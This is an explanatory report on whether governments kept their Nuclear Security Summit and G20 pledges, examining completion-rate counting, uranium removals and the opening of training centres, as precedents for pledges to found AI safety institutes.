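# Nuclear Security Summit and G20 pledges as precedents for AI safety institute pledges

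## Summits, national pledges and AI safety institutes

A summit-timed pledge is a promise that a government announces at an international summit or in the weeks before it. Such pledges are nearly always voluntary, and may involve providing money, passing a law, ratifying a treaty or opening an office. Officials who prepare a summit use the term "deliverable" for any concrete result or promise that a government plans to announce there. The first AI safety institutes began as summit-timed pledges. On successive days in November 2023, during the first global summit on AI safety, the United States and the United Kingdom each announced a government-backed body to test and study advanced AI systems.

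Governments have made promises of this sort for decades, and researchers have checked whether two large groups of them were kept. The first was made at the four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, where countries promised to guard or give up material usable in nuclear bombs. The second comes from the annual meetings of the G7 and the G20, two informal clubs of large economies. The AI institutes have a much shorter record, so the older pledges are an obvious place to look for what usually happens to such promises. The comparison needs care, though, because promising to ship uranium is very different from promising to set up a testing laboratory.

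### House gifts and gift baskets

Nuclear security means keeping bomb material away from thieves and terrorists. The material is separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent U-235, the fissile isotope). President Barack Obama made nuclear security a priority in a speech in Prague in April 2009, calling for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he brought leaders or their deputies from 47 countries to Washington.

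International agreements on nuclear security already existed. *Improving Nuclear Security* (Loukianova, 2015) lists the main ones as a 2004 Security Council resolution, a convention on nuclear terrorism that opened for signature in 2005, and an amendment that same year that strengthened the older convention on protecting nuclear material. But there was no universal, mandatory standard for guarding nuclear material, and governments were slow to ratify and apply what they had agreed.

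Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, an assessment from two Washington arms control groups, write that "continued skepticism in Washington over international treaties" pushed the Obama administration towards voluntary pledges instead of a stronger treaty. Gary Samore, Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, gave a different reason on the summit's closing day. He told reporters that countries jealously guard their freedom of action over nuclear material (White House, *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, 2010). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, can inspect a country to check that it is not diverting material to weapons, and can report violations to the Security Council, but it can only advise on how material is guarded. Samore thought a regime with enforcement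 powers was "not attainable" and that pursuing one would waste time.

The first explanation concerns American politics and the second concerns other countries' politics. They are compatible, and neither implies that the administration opposed treaties in general. It had just sent Congress the legislation it needed to finish ratifying the existing nuclear security treaties, and it pressed other governments to ratify them too.

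Countries attending the Nuclear Security Summits were asked for "house gifts" rather than a new treaty. A house gift was a voluntary pledge by one country to take a specific step on nuclear security. Samore said his team had used the summit "shamelessly as a forcing event". He reasoned that a leader who attends wants something to show for it, so officials must explain the subject to the leader, and projects that have sat in a ministry for years need a decision.

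Teams of officials, led by each leader's personal representative (the "sherpa"), negotiated the house gifts for months before the summits. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *The Nuclear Security Summits*, many gifts followed heavy lobbying by US embassies and by senior officials who offered technical help or political encouragement. Obama's popularity early in his presidency also helped. According to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS two years after the last summit, states with little earlier interest in nuclear security lined up with gifts to be photographed with him.

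Countries' pledges at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit varied greatly in substance. Ukraine promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium, and Norway promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years. Armenia's entry in the White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) lists only a treaty it had already ratified and an export control law it had already passed. Cann and colleagues explain that the organisers encouraged leaders to announce steps their countries would take or had recently completed. Counting steps completed before the announcement as fulfilled pledges can raise the completion rate.

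Governments had carried out most of the 2010 gifts by the time leaders met again in Seoul in 2012. Loukianova links that success to the introduction in Seoul of the gift basket, a joint statement in which a group of summit countries pledges the same set of steps outside the consensus communiqué. Sherpas refine the communiqué, the summit's closing text, for months in advance, and every participant must accept it. That process favours cautious wording, and one journalist at the 2010 briefing complained about how often "where appropriate" appeared in the text. A basket needs no consent from countries that stay out of it, so a few willing governments can promise more than all the participants would.

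Some baskets promised much more than others. In Seoul, four countries undertook a joint project on a new fuel that would let research reactors stop using highly enriched uranium, and 31 countries committed to better protection of nuclear information. Other baskets mostly described work that the signatories were already doing in other forums.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* gives the dates, attendance and number of baskets for each meeting. (The CSIS essay has 52 states in Seoul, one fewer than the other sources.)

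| Summit | Dates | Countries | Gift baskets | New at this meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | none | House gifts and a work plan |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | 13 | Six more countries; radiological sources join the agenda |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | 14 | A joint pledge to follow IAEA guidance |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | 21 | Action plans for five international bodies |

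Russia did not attend the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, professing "doubts regarding the added value" of the meeting. Loukianova thinks the dispute over Ukraine is a more likely explanation. Iran and North Korea were never invited. American officials had at first wanted only about twenty countries to attend. CSIS reports that excluded countries resented the selective guest list, and that this resentment later made it harder to extend the summits' work to other states.

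The summits were also narrow in scope. They dealt with civilian material, while military programmes held over 85 percent of the world's fissile material, so even if countries had kept every pledge, most of it would have stayed where it was.

Other negotiators nonetheless took up the method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* describes it as part of a wider shift from formal institutions to "opt-in" contributions by willing countries, and notes that the Global Health Security Agenda adopted something like the gift basket. According to Cann and colleagues, the national climate pledges of the 2015 Paris conference follow the same logic but add a detailed system of monitoring and reporting, which the nuclear summits never had.

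### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Russia was also a member from the late 1990s to 2014, so documents from that period refer to the G8. The G20 is a larger and more varied group of 19 countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. Its members include China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Its leaders have met regularly since the financial crisis of 2008. Neither group has a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. A different member takes the chair each year, hosts the summit and steers the drafting.

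The main product of each summit is again a communiqué, often long, that sets out what the leaders have agreed to do. A text between states creates legal duties only if the states intend it to, which they normally show by signing and ratifying a treaty. G7 and G20 leaders do neither, so the communiqué is not legally binding. No parliament votes on it, no court hears complaints about it, and a new government can drop its predecessor's promise without breaking any international obligation.

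The nuclear communiqués and house gifts were not legally binding. Cann and colleagues still call the pledges "politically binding" because a head of state or senior official made them in front of peers and could expect to discuss them at the next summit two years later. The pressure to keep them came from the prospect of embarrassment, and it depended on there being another summit.

At the Nuclear Security Summits, a country that brought a house gift wrote its own promise and could fit it to what it was able, or already planning, to do. G20 communiqués usually contain collective promises, so a researcher judging the results must first work out what each promise requires of a particular country, such as Indonesia. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has built a scoring method to address this problem.

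Leaders sometimes use summits to set up something tangible. At Kananaskis, Canada, in 2002, the G8 founded the Global Partnership to raise money and coordinate work on securing weapons material. The partnership later contributed to the Nuclear Security Summits. On AI, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems on 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI summit opened.

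### The AI summits and the institutes

Four international AI summits have taken place and Switzerland is preparing a fifth. The dates of the first four come from *AI Safety Summits*, a page kept by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that advises governments on the meetings.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023: governments, China's among them, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of intent on AI safety.
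- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted a smaller follow-up, which they had conceived as a check on progress since Bletchley.
- Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025: France named its meeting the AI Action Summit.
- New Delhi, India, 16–20 February 2026: India held the AI Impact Summit, where the Swiss president announced Geneva as the next venue.
- Geneva, Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027: the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

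The institutes date from the first of these summits. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes how the United States and Britain divided the work. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and was to turn the agency's general AI risk framework into practical tests and guidance that other agencies could use in making rules. The British government published its plan a day later. Its institute would examine and test new types of AI itself, with priority access to powerful computers, and would share its findings with the world. Seven leading AI companies agreed to let it test their next models before release.

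AI safety institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, develop better testing methods, and advise governments on the results. When they were founded, neither the UK nor the US institute could block a model's release, and both relied on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. Both governments have since renamed their institutes.

Samore's reasoning in 2010 has a close parallel at Bletchley. CSIS quotes no treaty plan from the summit, and a policymaker familiar with the talks expected no binding international rules on AI any time soon and saw the G7 code as a way to establish common language first. A government that wanted to show commitment in November 2023 had to take a step of its own, and an institute was something it could announce at the summit.

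The Swiss hosts of the 2027 Geneva AI summit now face the question of whether such announcements have much effect. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises partnerships and initiatives with a lasting effect beyond the summit. Participants in consultations reported in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) voiced clear frustration with summits that end in declarations of principle.

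### Three questions for every pledge

The same three questions apply to a uranium shipment, a G20 promise and an AI institute.

Most of the evidence on whether governments kept their pledges comes from the governments themselves. After 2010, the Nuclear Security Summits invited each country to submit a voluntary national progress report. Countries rejected a common template and were at first reluctant to report at all on promises that were not legally binding. More than 90 percent of participants still reported in 2012 and 2014, but each used its own format, so outside trackers have to decide which pledges count as fulfilled.

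A country can also keep a promise without achieving its purpose. The promised act is the output, and the change it was meant to bring about is the outcome. When Ukraine shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium before the Seoul summit, the output was the removal and the outcome was a lower risk of theft, which became easier to appreciate when conflict broke out over Crimea in 2014. Trackers can confirm the removal from shipping records, but the lower risk has to be argued for, because nobody can observe a theft that did not occur.

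Additionality is the part of an action that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the summit. On the day the 2010 summit closed, the United States and Russia signed the missing part of an agreement to dispose of 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium each. Clinton and Putin had announced the deal in 2000, but it had stalled for ten years over details of implementation. Samore presented the signing as a result of Obama's commitment. He also said, however, that negotiators had stepped up their work when Obama took office, so the summit may have determined little more than the signing date.

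The uranium removals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Loukianova reports that sixteen countries and Taiwan gave up all their weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2009, before the first summit, largely with American help. Some of the countries that did so after 2010 would surely have done so without the summits.

Whether a pledge's result lasts depends partly on what the government promised. Uranium that has left a country stays gone unless somebody makes or imports more, and the former owner has nothing further to pay. A training centre or testing institute needs staff, a budget and ministers' support every year. As the last nuclear summit approached, Cann and colleagues saw a danger that progress would not last, because countries had been finishing their projects in time for the next meeting and there would be none after 2016.

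## The pledges of the 2010 Washington summit and how many were kept

The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security tracked the house gifts of the first Nuclear Security Summit in a series of joint reports. Golan-Vilella, Marchesano and Williams (2011) found that governments had completed about 60 percent of them a year after the meeting. In March 2012, days before the Seoul summit, Cann and colleagues put the share at about 80 percent. In the final report of the series, published in 2016, Cann and colleagues wrote that countries had fulfilled more than 90 percent by the time of the Seoul summit.

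These figures are completion rates, meaning the share of listed pledges that a tracker judges governments to have carried out by a certain date. Changes to the list can affect the rate as easily as government action can, so it matters who wrote the list and what counted as finished.

### Who wrote the list, and who marked it

Most of the list comes from a highlights document that the White House published at the close of the 2010 summit, with entries for 29 countries and the IAEA but none for the United States. For the 2012 report, Cann and colleagues added twelve American items to these entries, taken from the US national statement, for balance. Other leaders may have promised more in their own national statements, but most of those never became public, so the list records what the host government chose to publicise.

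Seventeen of the 47 countries at the summit have no listed pledges, including some that held large amounts of nuclear material. According to the 2012 profiles, South Africa had 610 to 760 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the Netherlands had slightly more, and Pakistan had about 2.75 tons, nearly all of it for weapons. Because these seventeen countries had no listed pledges, they could not lower the completion rate.

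The trackers also left out the communiqué and the work plan, which all 47 governments had endorsed, because they found these heavily caveated texts too vague to check country by country. They had no obvious alternative, but the communiqué contained the summit's largest aim, securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and the completion rate doesn't measure progress toward it. Davenport (2012), in *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit*, warned on the day the report came out that even keeping every national pledge would not secure the world's material. Her co-author Michelle Cann was blunter in the Arms Control Association's press release, *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*, saying that the commitments on the books "will not get the job done".

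The 2012 team judged progress mainly from open sources up to February of that year, such as IAEA reports and governments' statements at the agency's annual conference. They also used replies to a questionnaire that the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental experts, had sent to all 47 governments in the autumn of 2010. They acknowledged that they could have missed some progress, because nuclear security is secretive and some governments were probably saving good news for the Seoul summit.

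Each pledge received one of three marks: completed, in progress, or no progress evident. There was no mark for a promise kept late, and none for a promise abandoned. Some of the "completed" marks look generous:

- South Korea had "completed" its pledge to host the 2012 summit, which was still days away when the report came out.
- Norway had promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years. Less than two years in, the trackers marked this completed because an IAEA report named Norway as a contributor. The agency's reports name the donors but do not give the amounts.
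- The White House had Kazakhstan hosting an event in June 2010 for the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary group of states. Kazakhstan hosted one in September. The 2012 entry drops the month and marks the pledge completed.
- The United States had "completed" the development and deployment of new neutron detectors on the strength of a finding by congressional auditors that the technology was mature enough to consider for future use.

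Other marks were strict. Mexico was still marked "in progress" after its last highly enriched uranium had left the country, because it had also promised to convert a reactor and had published no date for that. Some errors therefore lower the completion rate, but more seem to raise it.

### From 60 percent to 90

The first rise, from 60 to 80 percent, remains when the American pledges are excluded. Golan-Vilella and colleagues counted 54 commitments by 29 countries, leaving out the United States. The country entries in the 2012 report come to 66 pledges by 30 countries, or 54 without the twelve American ones. The trackers marked 44 of those 54, or 81 percent, as completed. Governments finished about a dozen more pledges between the spring of 2011 and February 2012. Many of these were already well advanced at the first count. A 2011 release carried by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which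 helped to fund the work, reported notable progress on a further 30 percent.

(The published totals differ slightly. Davenport and an Arms Control Association fact sheet both give 67 pledges, which matches the 66 country entries plus one by the IAEA, a promise to finish revising its guidance on physical protection.)

The increase from 80 to more than 90 percent is harder to believe. Cann and colleagues kept the figure of about 80 percent when they revised the 2012 report on 20 March, six days before the Seoul summit opened. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gave the same figure that month, and so did the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit* (2012), written during the summit. An Arms Control Association article from after the summit said "more than 80 percent" had been completed beforehand. Four years later the same association published a figure of more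 than 90 percent for the same pledges as of the same date, without showing a count.

Thirteen of the 66 pledges were still open in February 2012. What the trackers published then and later can be used to check, pledge by pledge, whether governments rushed to finish in those last few weeks.

Argentina did not join the nuclear terrorism convention until 2016. Canada's returns of its own reactor fuel were to run until 2018. Canada had also promised to help fund the removal of uranium from Vietnam, which was not complete until July 2013. The United States was still developing the fuel it needed to convert its last six reactors, and its treaty legislation had not left committee in either house of Congress. Kazakhstan had published no timetable for converting a research reactor and had made no visible progress on a training centre that it had promised only to "consider". Those seven pledges almost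 certainly remained unfulfilled. If governments had finished the other six in March 2012, the total would have reached 59 of 66, or 89 percent.

At least two of the six saw real movement. Ukraine and Mexico both gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium that month, according to *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), a report from the Arms Control Association and the Fissile Materials Working Group. Australia's parliament had also cleared the way for a treaty ratification on 28 February. This small late rush cannot account for the whole difference.

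The rest probably comes from a difference in counting. The 2016 report refers to 60 house gifts, but the 2012 entries add up to 66. Adding Ukraine's and Mexico's pledges to the 53 completed ones gives 55, which is 92 percent of 60 but 83 percent of 66. Using a rounded total of 60 could by itself produce the higher figure.

The 90 percent figure published in 2016 may instead repeat one already circulating in Seoul. In the week of the summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2012) published "over 90 percent" in an opinion article. An account of the meeting on the New Zealand news site Scoop also gives 90 percent, in a passage about the progress reports participants brought. If the figure came from those reports, it relied on governments' assessments of their own progress. Neither explanation is certain. A published pledge-by-pledge count supports a figure between 80 and 83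 percent just before the Seoul summit, and nobody has published one that supports 90.

### What happened to the uranium

Eight of the 66 pledges were to give up highly enriched uranium, help another country do so, or switch a reactor from it to low-enriched fuel, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. These pledges were the closest to the summit's purpose. By February 2012 the trackers had marked one of the eight, Chile's, as completed.

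Chile had removed its highly enriched uranium before the summit opened. Early in 2010 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs most American removals, worked with the Chilean nuclear commission to take all 18 kilograms out of two research centres, along with more than 400 radiological sources. The White House list recorded the removal in the past tense: "Removed all highly enriched uranium (18kgs) in March 2010". The shipment owed little to the summit. In January 2009, three months before Obama's Prague speech, the United States authorised itself to accept limited amounts of spent fuel that it had not originally supplied, and Chile's was the first uranium shipment to follow.

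Even so, the 2012 report lists Chile's removal among its leading examples of a completed pledge, and in April 2011 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that Chile had given up its uranium "since the Summit". This credit was arbitrary. Turkey also attended the summit and had cleared out its own highly enriched uranium in January 2010, two months before Chile, but it got no credit because the White House listed no Turkish pledge.

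Ukraine made a harder promise, to give up half of its uranium by the end of 2010 and the rest by the next summit. In May 2010 it returned 56 kilograms of spent fuel to Russia. In December the United States announced that another 50 kilograms, this time of unused fuel, had left institutes in Kiev, Kharkiv and Sevastopol. The two shipments removed about two-thirds of the stock, more than the half Ukraine had promised by the first deadline.

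In September 2011 Ukraine and the United States signed a memorandum under which the Americans would help remove the remaining uranium and modernise Ukraine's civilian nuclear research. The help, which officials expected to cost more than $60 million, included converting reactors to low-enriched fuel and building a neutron source for making medical isotopes, due to open in 2014. The last highly enriched uranium left in March 2012, in time for the Seoul summit. Ukraine kept its promise, but with that much American funding its house gift looks more like one side of a bargain than a voluntary national step.

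Mexico's pledge depended on outside help. Canada, Mexico and the United States announced a joint project at the 2010 summit to convert Mexico's only research reactor and remove its fuel, and Canada contributed about $5 million. An August 2011 agreement with the IAEA called for the United States to supply 113 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in exchange for 10.8 kilograms enriched to 70 percent, together with other fuel assemblies. The material had left Mexico by March 2012.

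Vietnam had also started early. It had partly converted its Dalat research reactor in 2007, with American help, and sent 4.3 kilograms of unused fuel back to Russia. A December 2010 agreement covered full conversion, and the last highly enriched uranium left the country in July 2013, after the Seoul summit but before the one in The Hague.

Canada's pledge about its own fuel had a much longer deadline. Between 2010 and 2018, it would return a large stock of spent fuel to the United States from Chalk River, the Ontario laboratory where it makes medical isotopes. In 2012 the pledge could fairly be rated only as in progress. The deadline fell two years after the last summit, so no Canadian leader would have to account for the final result at a summit. Meanwhile, Canada was still importing about 15 kilograms of new highly enriched uranium a year to produce isotopes, a practice it had promised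 to end in 2016.

The American pledge to convert six more reactors also moved slowly. The United States had already converted the 20 that could run on existing low-enriched fuel, and the other six needed a fuel that did not yet exist. The Energy Department had been aiming for 2014, but the trackers thought it unlikely to meet that date.

Kazakhstan made the pledge that covered the most highly enriched uranium, and the material stayed in the country. Kazakhstan had promised to work with the United States to secure fuel from the BN-350, a closed Soviet reactor that had once bred plutonium for weapons. By November 2010 the two governments had moved more than 10 tons of highly enriched uranium and 3 tons of weapons-grade plutonium to a guarded store in the east of the country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that this was enough for 775 weapons. The move took twelve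 shipments over a year, so it must have begun before the summit. Kazakhstan's other uranium pledge was far smaller. By the autumn of 2011 it had diluted 33 kilograms of research reactor fuel to low-enriched uranium, but the reactor still awaited conversion.

The completion rate leaves out the clearest broken promise of the period, because Belarus, which made it, was not at the 2010 summit. In December 2010 Belarus declared that it would give up all its highly enriched uranium, more than 280 kilograms, before the 2012 summit in Seoul, and South Korea planned to invite it if it did. Belarus withdrew the promise in August 2011, after the United States had imposed sanctions on Belarusian companies over political repression. It had shipped out more than 84 kilograms in October and November 2010, before making the promise.

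Adding Belarus to the list would hardly change the rate, since 53 of 67 is still 79 percent. But the omission is serious when measured in kilograms, because Belarus had promised more uranium than the roughly 190 kilograms that Chile, Mexico and Ukraine gave up in total. The case also shows how much a removal pledge could depend on a government's relations with Washington, which usually organised the shipment and paid for much of it.

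Poland, by contrast, had no entry on the White House list, but it sent more than 450 kilograms of uranium in spent fuel back to Russia over the twelve months to October 2010. That was more than twice what the three countries with completed removal pledges gave up by the Seoul summit. Counting only listed pledges misses both the largest removal of those years and the largest reversal.

### Leaving out what was already done

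In a separate paper for the US-Korea Institute, Cann (2012) acknowledged that countries had completed some commitments before the 2010 summit, such as Britain's ratification of the nuclear terrorism convention in September 2009. It is unclear how much these cases matter to the 80 percent figure.

The 2012 report gives totals of about 80 percent completed and 16 percent in progress, but no tally to support them. A count from its country entries gives 53 completed, 12 in progress and one with no evident progress. These counts work out to 80 percent completed and 18 percent in progress, close to the published figures.

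Excluding only the two best-known cases, Chile's uranium and Britain's ratification, leaves 51 of 64 pledges completed, which is still about 80 percent.

But by the trackers' own dates, there are more such cases. Armenia passed its export control law in November 2009, Egypt its nuclear law in March 2010 and Malaysia its export control law shortly before the summit. The United Arab Emirates and Italy had already signed agreements with the United States to put radiation detectors in their ports. Georgia signed its instrument of approval for the nuclear terrorism convention on 7 April, five days before leaders met. The IAEA security review that Finland "invited" had taken place in June 2009. Two of the American items also described past work: a budget request already sent to Congress, and a successful effort in 2009 to give nuclear security its own line in the IAEA's budget.

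That brings the total to eleven. Finland is the doubtful case, because it was also planning a follow-up review for 2012 and may have meant that one. Britain's other treaty pledge stays in the count because the trackers give only the month of ratification, April 2010. The verb tenses in the White House list do not help much with such cases, since it says Argentina "joined" the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Argentina did two months after the summit.

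| Pledges counted | Number | Marked completed, February 2012 | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All country entries | 66 | 53 | 80% |
| Without Chile's removal and Britain's 2009 ratification | 64 | 51 | 80% |
| Without all eleven finished before the summit | 55 | 42 | 76% |
| Only uranium removals and reactor conversions | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Everything except uranium removals and reactor conversions | 58 | 52 | 90% |

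Excluding the eleven pledges completed before the summit lowers the completion rate by only four points, from 80 to 76 percent, because each one is removed from both the completed count and the total. The high rate therefore doesn't depend mainly on earlier work. Still, those eleven were about a fifth of the 53 completed pledges, which leaves 42 completed afterwards.

Those 42 completed pledges include a few events counted twice. The United States and Russia each got credit for signing the plutonium disposal protocol, which they did at the summit, though disposal was not due to start until 2018. Canada and the United States each got credit when the G8 extended the Global Partnership in 2011. Counting each event once lowers the 76 percent completion rate by less than a percentage point.

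The bottom two rows of the table matter more. Countries had completed nine in ten of their promises to fund, host, join, announce, sign or legislate, but only one of the eight uranium and reactor pledges, Chile's. The other seven were among the twelve pledges still in progress, and four of the remaining five were treaty ratifications. The low rate is partly excusable, because shipping reactor fuel across borders takes years and the February 2012 deadline was arbitrary. Mexico's uranium had gone or was about to go, Ukraine was two-thirds done, and Vietnam had finished by the summer of 2013. Even so, the "80 percent completed" figure does not measure the rate at which countries were giving up bomb material.

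### The 935 commitments

People now most readily quote a much larger figure, which covers the whole series of summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that countries made more than 935 "distinct commitments" between 2010 and 2016, with 8 to 30 per country and an average of 18. In the same report, Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, describes the 935 as house gifts.

A chart a few pages later shows more than 70 national commitments at the 2010 summit and more than 100 at each of the next three, or at least 370 in all. The earlier total is some 560 higher. Although the chart's figures are minimums, that gap is too large to be explained by rounding down, so the two totals must cover different things.

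The report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues draws mainly on the national progress reports that governments brought to the 2012, 2014 and 2016 summits, and sorts their contents into a profile for each country. The profiles of Algeria, Argentina and Armenia each have 14 entries, not counting the joint statements that each country signed. That is close enough to the average of 18 to suggest that the figure of 935 is the total number of profile entries, perhaps with some or all of the joint statements added.

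Many of those entries are not promises in the ordinary sense. Argentina's include hosting the first preparatory meeting for the Seoul summit, and one of Armenia's is that it presented a national report to the UN's disarmament office. Australia's include its support for more than 150 regional training courses since 2005, which seems to conflict with the rule against counting work completed before the summits began. Others are clearly commitments, such as Algeria's pledge to use only low-enriched uranium. Algeria also has an entry for hosting IAEA meetings, dated 2010 among other years, but the 2012 report lists no Algerian commitment from the Washington summit.

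The 2018 catalogue of activity is useful and open about its limits. It distinguishes completed work from continuing work "as much as possible through verb tenses", and draft profiles were sent to the embassies for confirmation. But a verb tense can show only whether a government describes something as finished, not whether the government had promised it beforehand.

The 935 should not be treated as a larger version of the 2010 list, because it comes from governments' accounts of what they have done, and those accounts seldom mention promises that were quietly dropped. The 2012 trackers started with the promises and looked for results, so they could find that nothing had happened, as with Kazakhstan's training centre. The 935 therefore has no completion rate, and it would be wrong to supply one by assuming that nearly all of it was done. For the number of pledges made at the four summits,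 the chart's total of 370 or more is the better guide.

### How many countries still hold the material

The other headline result is the fall in the number of countries with weapons-usable material. The 2016 report by Cann and colleagues gives a fall from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. Kutchesfahani and colleagues, discussing what the summit commitments had sped up, give a fall from more than 50 to 22.

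Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Holgate writes in the 2018 report that the material was "at one point" in more than 50 countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades supplying research reactors to their friends and clients. Since 32 countries still had it in 2010, at least 18 had given it up before the first summit. This is close to Loukianova's count of sixteen countries and Taiwan between 1992 and 2009. So nearly two-thirds of the fall from 50 to 22 came before any leader made a pledge at a Nuclear Security Summit. During the summit years, the number fell from 32 to 24.

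Even that smaller number is somewhat uncertain. The 2016 report says elsewhere that twelve countries became free of highly enriched uranium during the summits, and the 2018 report says that at least eight participating states eliminated their stocks. The 2018 report also lists 14 countries with dates, from Serbia in December 2010 to Ghana in August 2017, although the list's heading covers only the period up to April 2016. Ten of the 14 had finished by the end of 2015, compared with the eight implied by subtracting 24 from 32. Different thresholds may explain some of these discrepancies. The 2012 report, for instance, counts a country as cleared if it has less than a kilogram left in old filters and scraps.

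The dated list is stricter than the 2012 report in that it begins in April 2010, which excludes Chile. It is looser in that five of its 14 countries (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit, so they could not have brought a house gift to one. Their removals were part of a wider clean-out that was already under way, and the main American programme for it, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, began in 2004.

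Cann and colleagues estimate that governments recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of weapons-usable material during the summit years. This was less than a tenth of one percent of the world's stock, which the American national statement of 2010 put at over 2,000 tons. The main gain was that material could be stolen from fewer places, since a country that has given up its last few kilograms has none left to steal.

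## Nuclear security training centres promised at the summits

At the 2010 summit, Japan, China and India pledged to set up national centres to train the people who guard and account for nuclear material, and Kazakhstan said it would consider hosting one. Officials called these bodies "centres of excellence". Of the nuclear pledges, these are the most like pledges to create AI safety institutes, since in both cases a government announces a new national body that no treaty requires.

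### From announcement to opening

Japan moved fastest, establishing its centre at Tokai in December 2010, eight months after the summit, and holding the opening ceremony in February 2011. Constantin, Newman and Isaacs (2017), in *Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence in Asia*, report that the education and science ministry pays for the centre and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a research organisation, manages it. JAEA had run a nonproliferation science centre since 2005, which probably explains why Japan moved so quickly.

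South Korea's promise is harder to date. Salisbury and Hobbs (2015), in *Centers of Excellence in East Asia*, place it at the 2010 summit, but both the 2012 tracking report and Constantin and colleagues say the government announced the centre in September 2010. The later date is more likely, since the White House list of summit pledges does not include a South Korean training centre. Construction began in 2012. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, a public body, opened the centre, an academy in Daejeon, in February 2014. It had been due to open in 2013. Constantin and colleagues mention no foreign contribution to the building, although experts from American laboratories and the IAEA help to teach there.

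China started with a much larger plan and no existing institution to house it. In January 2011 its atomic energy authority signed a cost-sharing memorandum with the US Department of Energy. China would finance and run the centre on the outskirts of Beijing, and the Americans would supply the security equipment. Workers laid the foundations in 2013 and finished construction in December 2015. The centre opened in March 2016.

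When India's centre opened depends on what counts as opening. The government approved the Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership in September 2010 as the sixth research unit of its Department of Atomic Energy, to be built in Haryana, about 55 kilometres from Delhi airport. In September 2011 India's Atomic Energy Commission announced that a training course in New Delhi that November would launch the centre. Constantin and colleagues still described the campus as under construction in August 2017. Shankar IAS Parliament, an Indian site for civil service candidates, dates the first international programmes on campus to 2017 in *Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership*.

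None of these reviews gives an opening date for a centre in Kazakhstan. Heyes (2012), in *An Assessment of the Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence*, found the Kazakh proposal still under evaluation two years after the summit, but also listed Kazakhstan among the countries where the IAEA planned to support a centre.

| Country | Date of promise | Mark in the 2012 tracking report | Opening | Delay in years | Next summit after the opening |
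|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2010 | Completed | December 2010 | 0.7 | Seoul, 15 months later |
| South Korea | September 2010 | Not on the list | February 2014 | 3.4 | The Hague, the following month |
| China | April 2010 | Completed | March 2016 | 5.9 | Washington, the same month |
| India | April 2010 | Completed | 2017 (first programmes on campus) | about 7 | None |
| Kazakhstan | April 2010 ("consider") | No progress evident | No date in the reviews | – | – |

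Two of the four centres opened within weeks of a later summit. A JAEA (2016) slide dated 9 February scheduled the Chinese centre to open in the first quarter of 2016, and the last summit began on 31 March. Construction had finished in December 2015, so the summit may have determined the date of the opening ceremony without speeding up the work. South Korea's opening was delayed from 2013 to February 2014, the last full month before its president was due to report in The Hague.

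A centre's opening date can also mislead, because a country may have started training people earlier. From 2010 to 2012, before the foundations were laid in Beijing, China's centre ran 20 seminars and courses for more than 500 nuclear security staff, about 100 of them from other countries in the region. For these early courses, teachers and a hired room mattered far more than the new building.

### What counted as completion in 2012

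Cann and colleagues marked the Chinese, Indian and Japanese pledges as completed in February 2012. Only Japan had a centre in operation by then.

China had pledged to "announce cooperation" on a centre and India to "announce the creation" of one. Read literally, both pledges had been met by the time the two countries' leaders left Washington. The trackers required slightly more. For China they accepted the January 2011 memorandum, and for India they accepted memoranda with the United States and Russia and the plan to launch the centre with the New Delhi course.

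The body of the tracking report states that construction in Beijing would start only after a project review and that the Indian campus was still being built. The executive summary omits both facts. Its examples of completed commitments include "new nuclear security centers of excellence, conferences, and training activities" in nine countries, among them China, India, Japan, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

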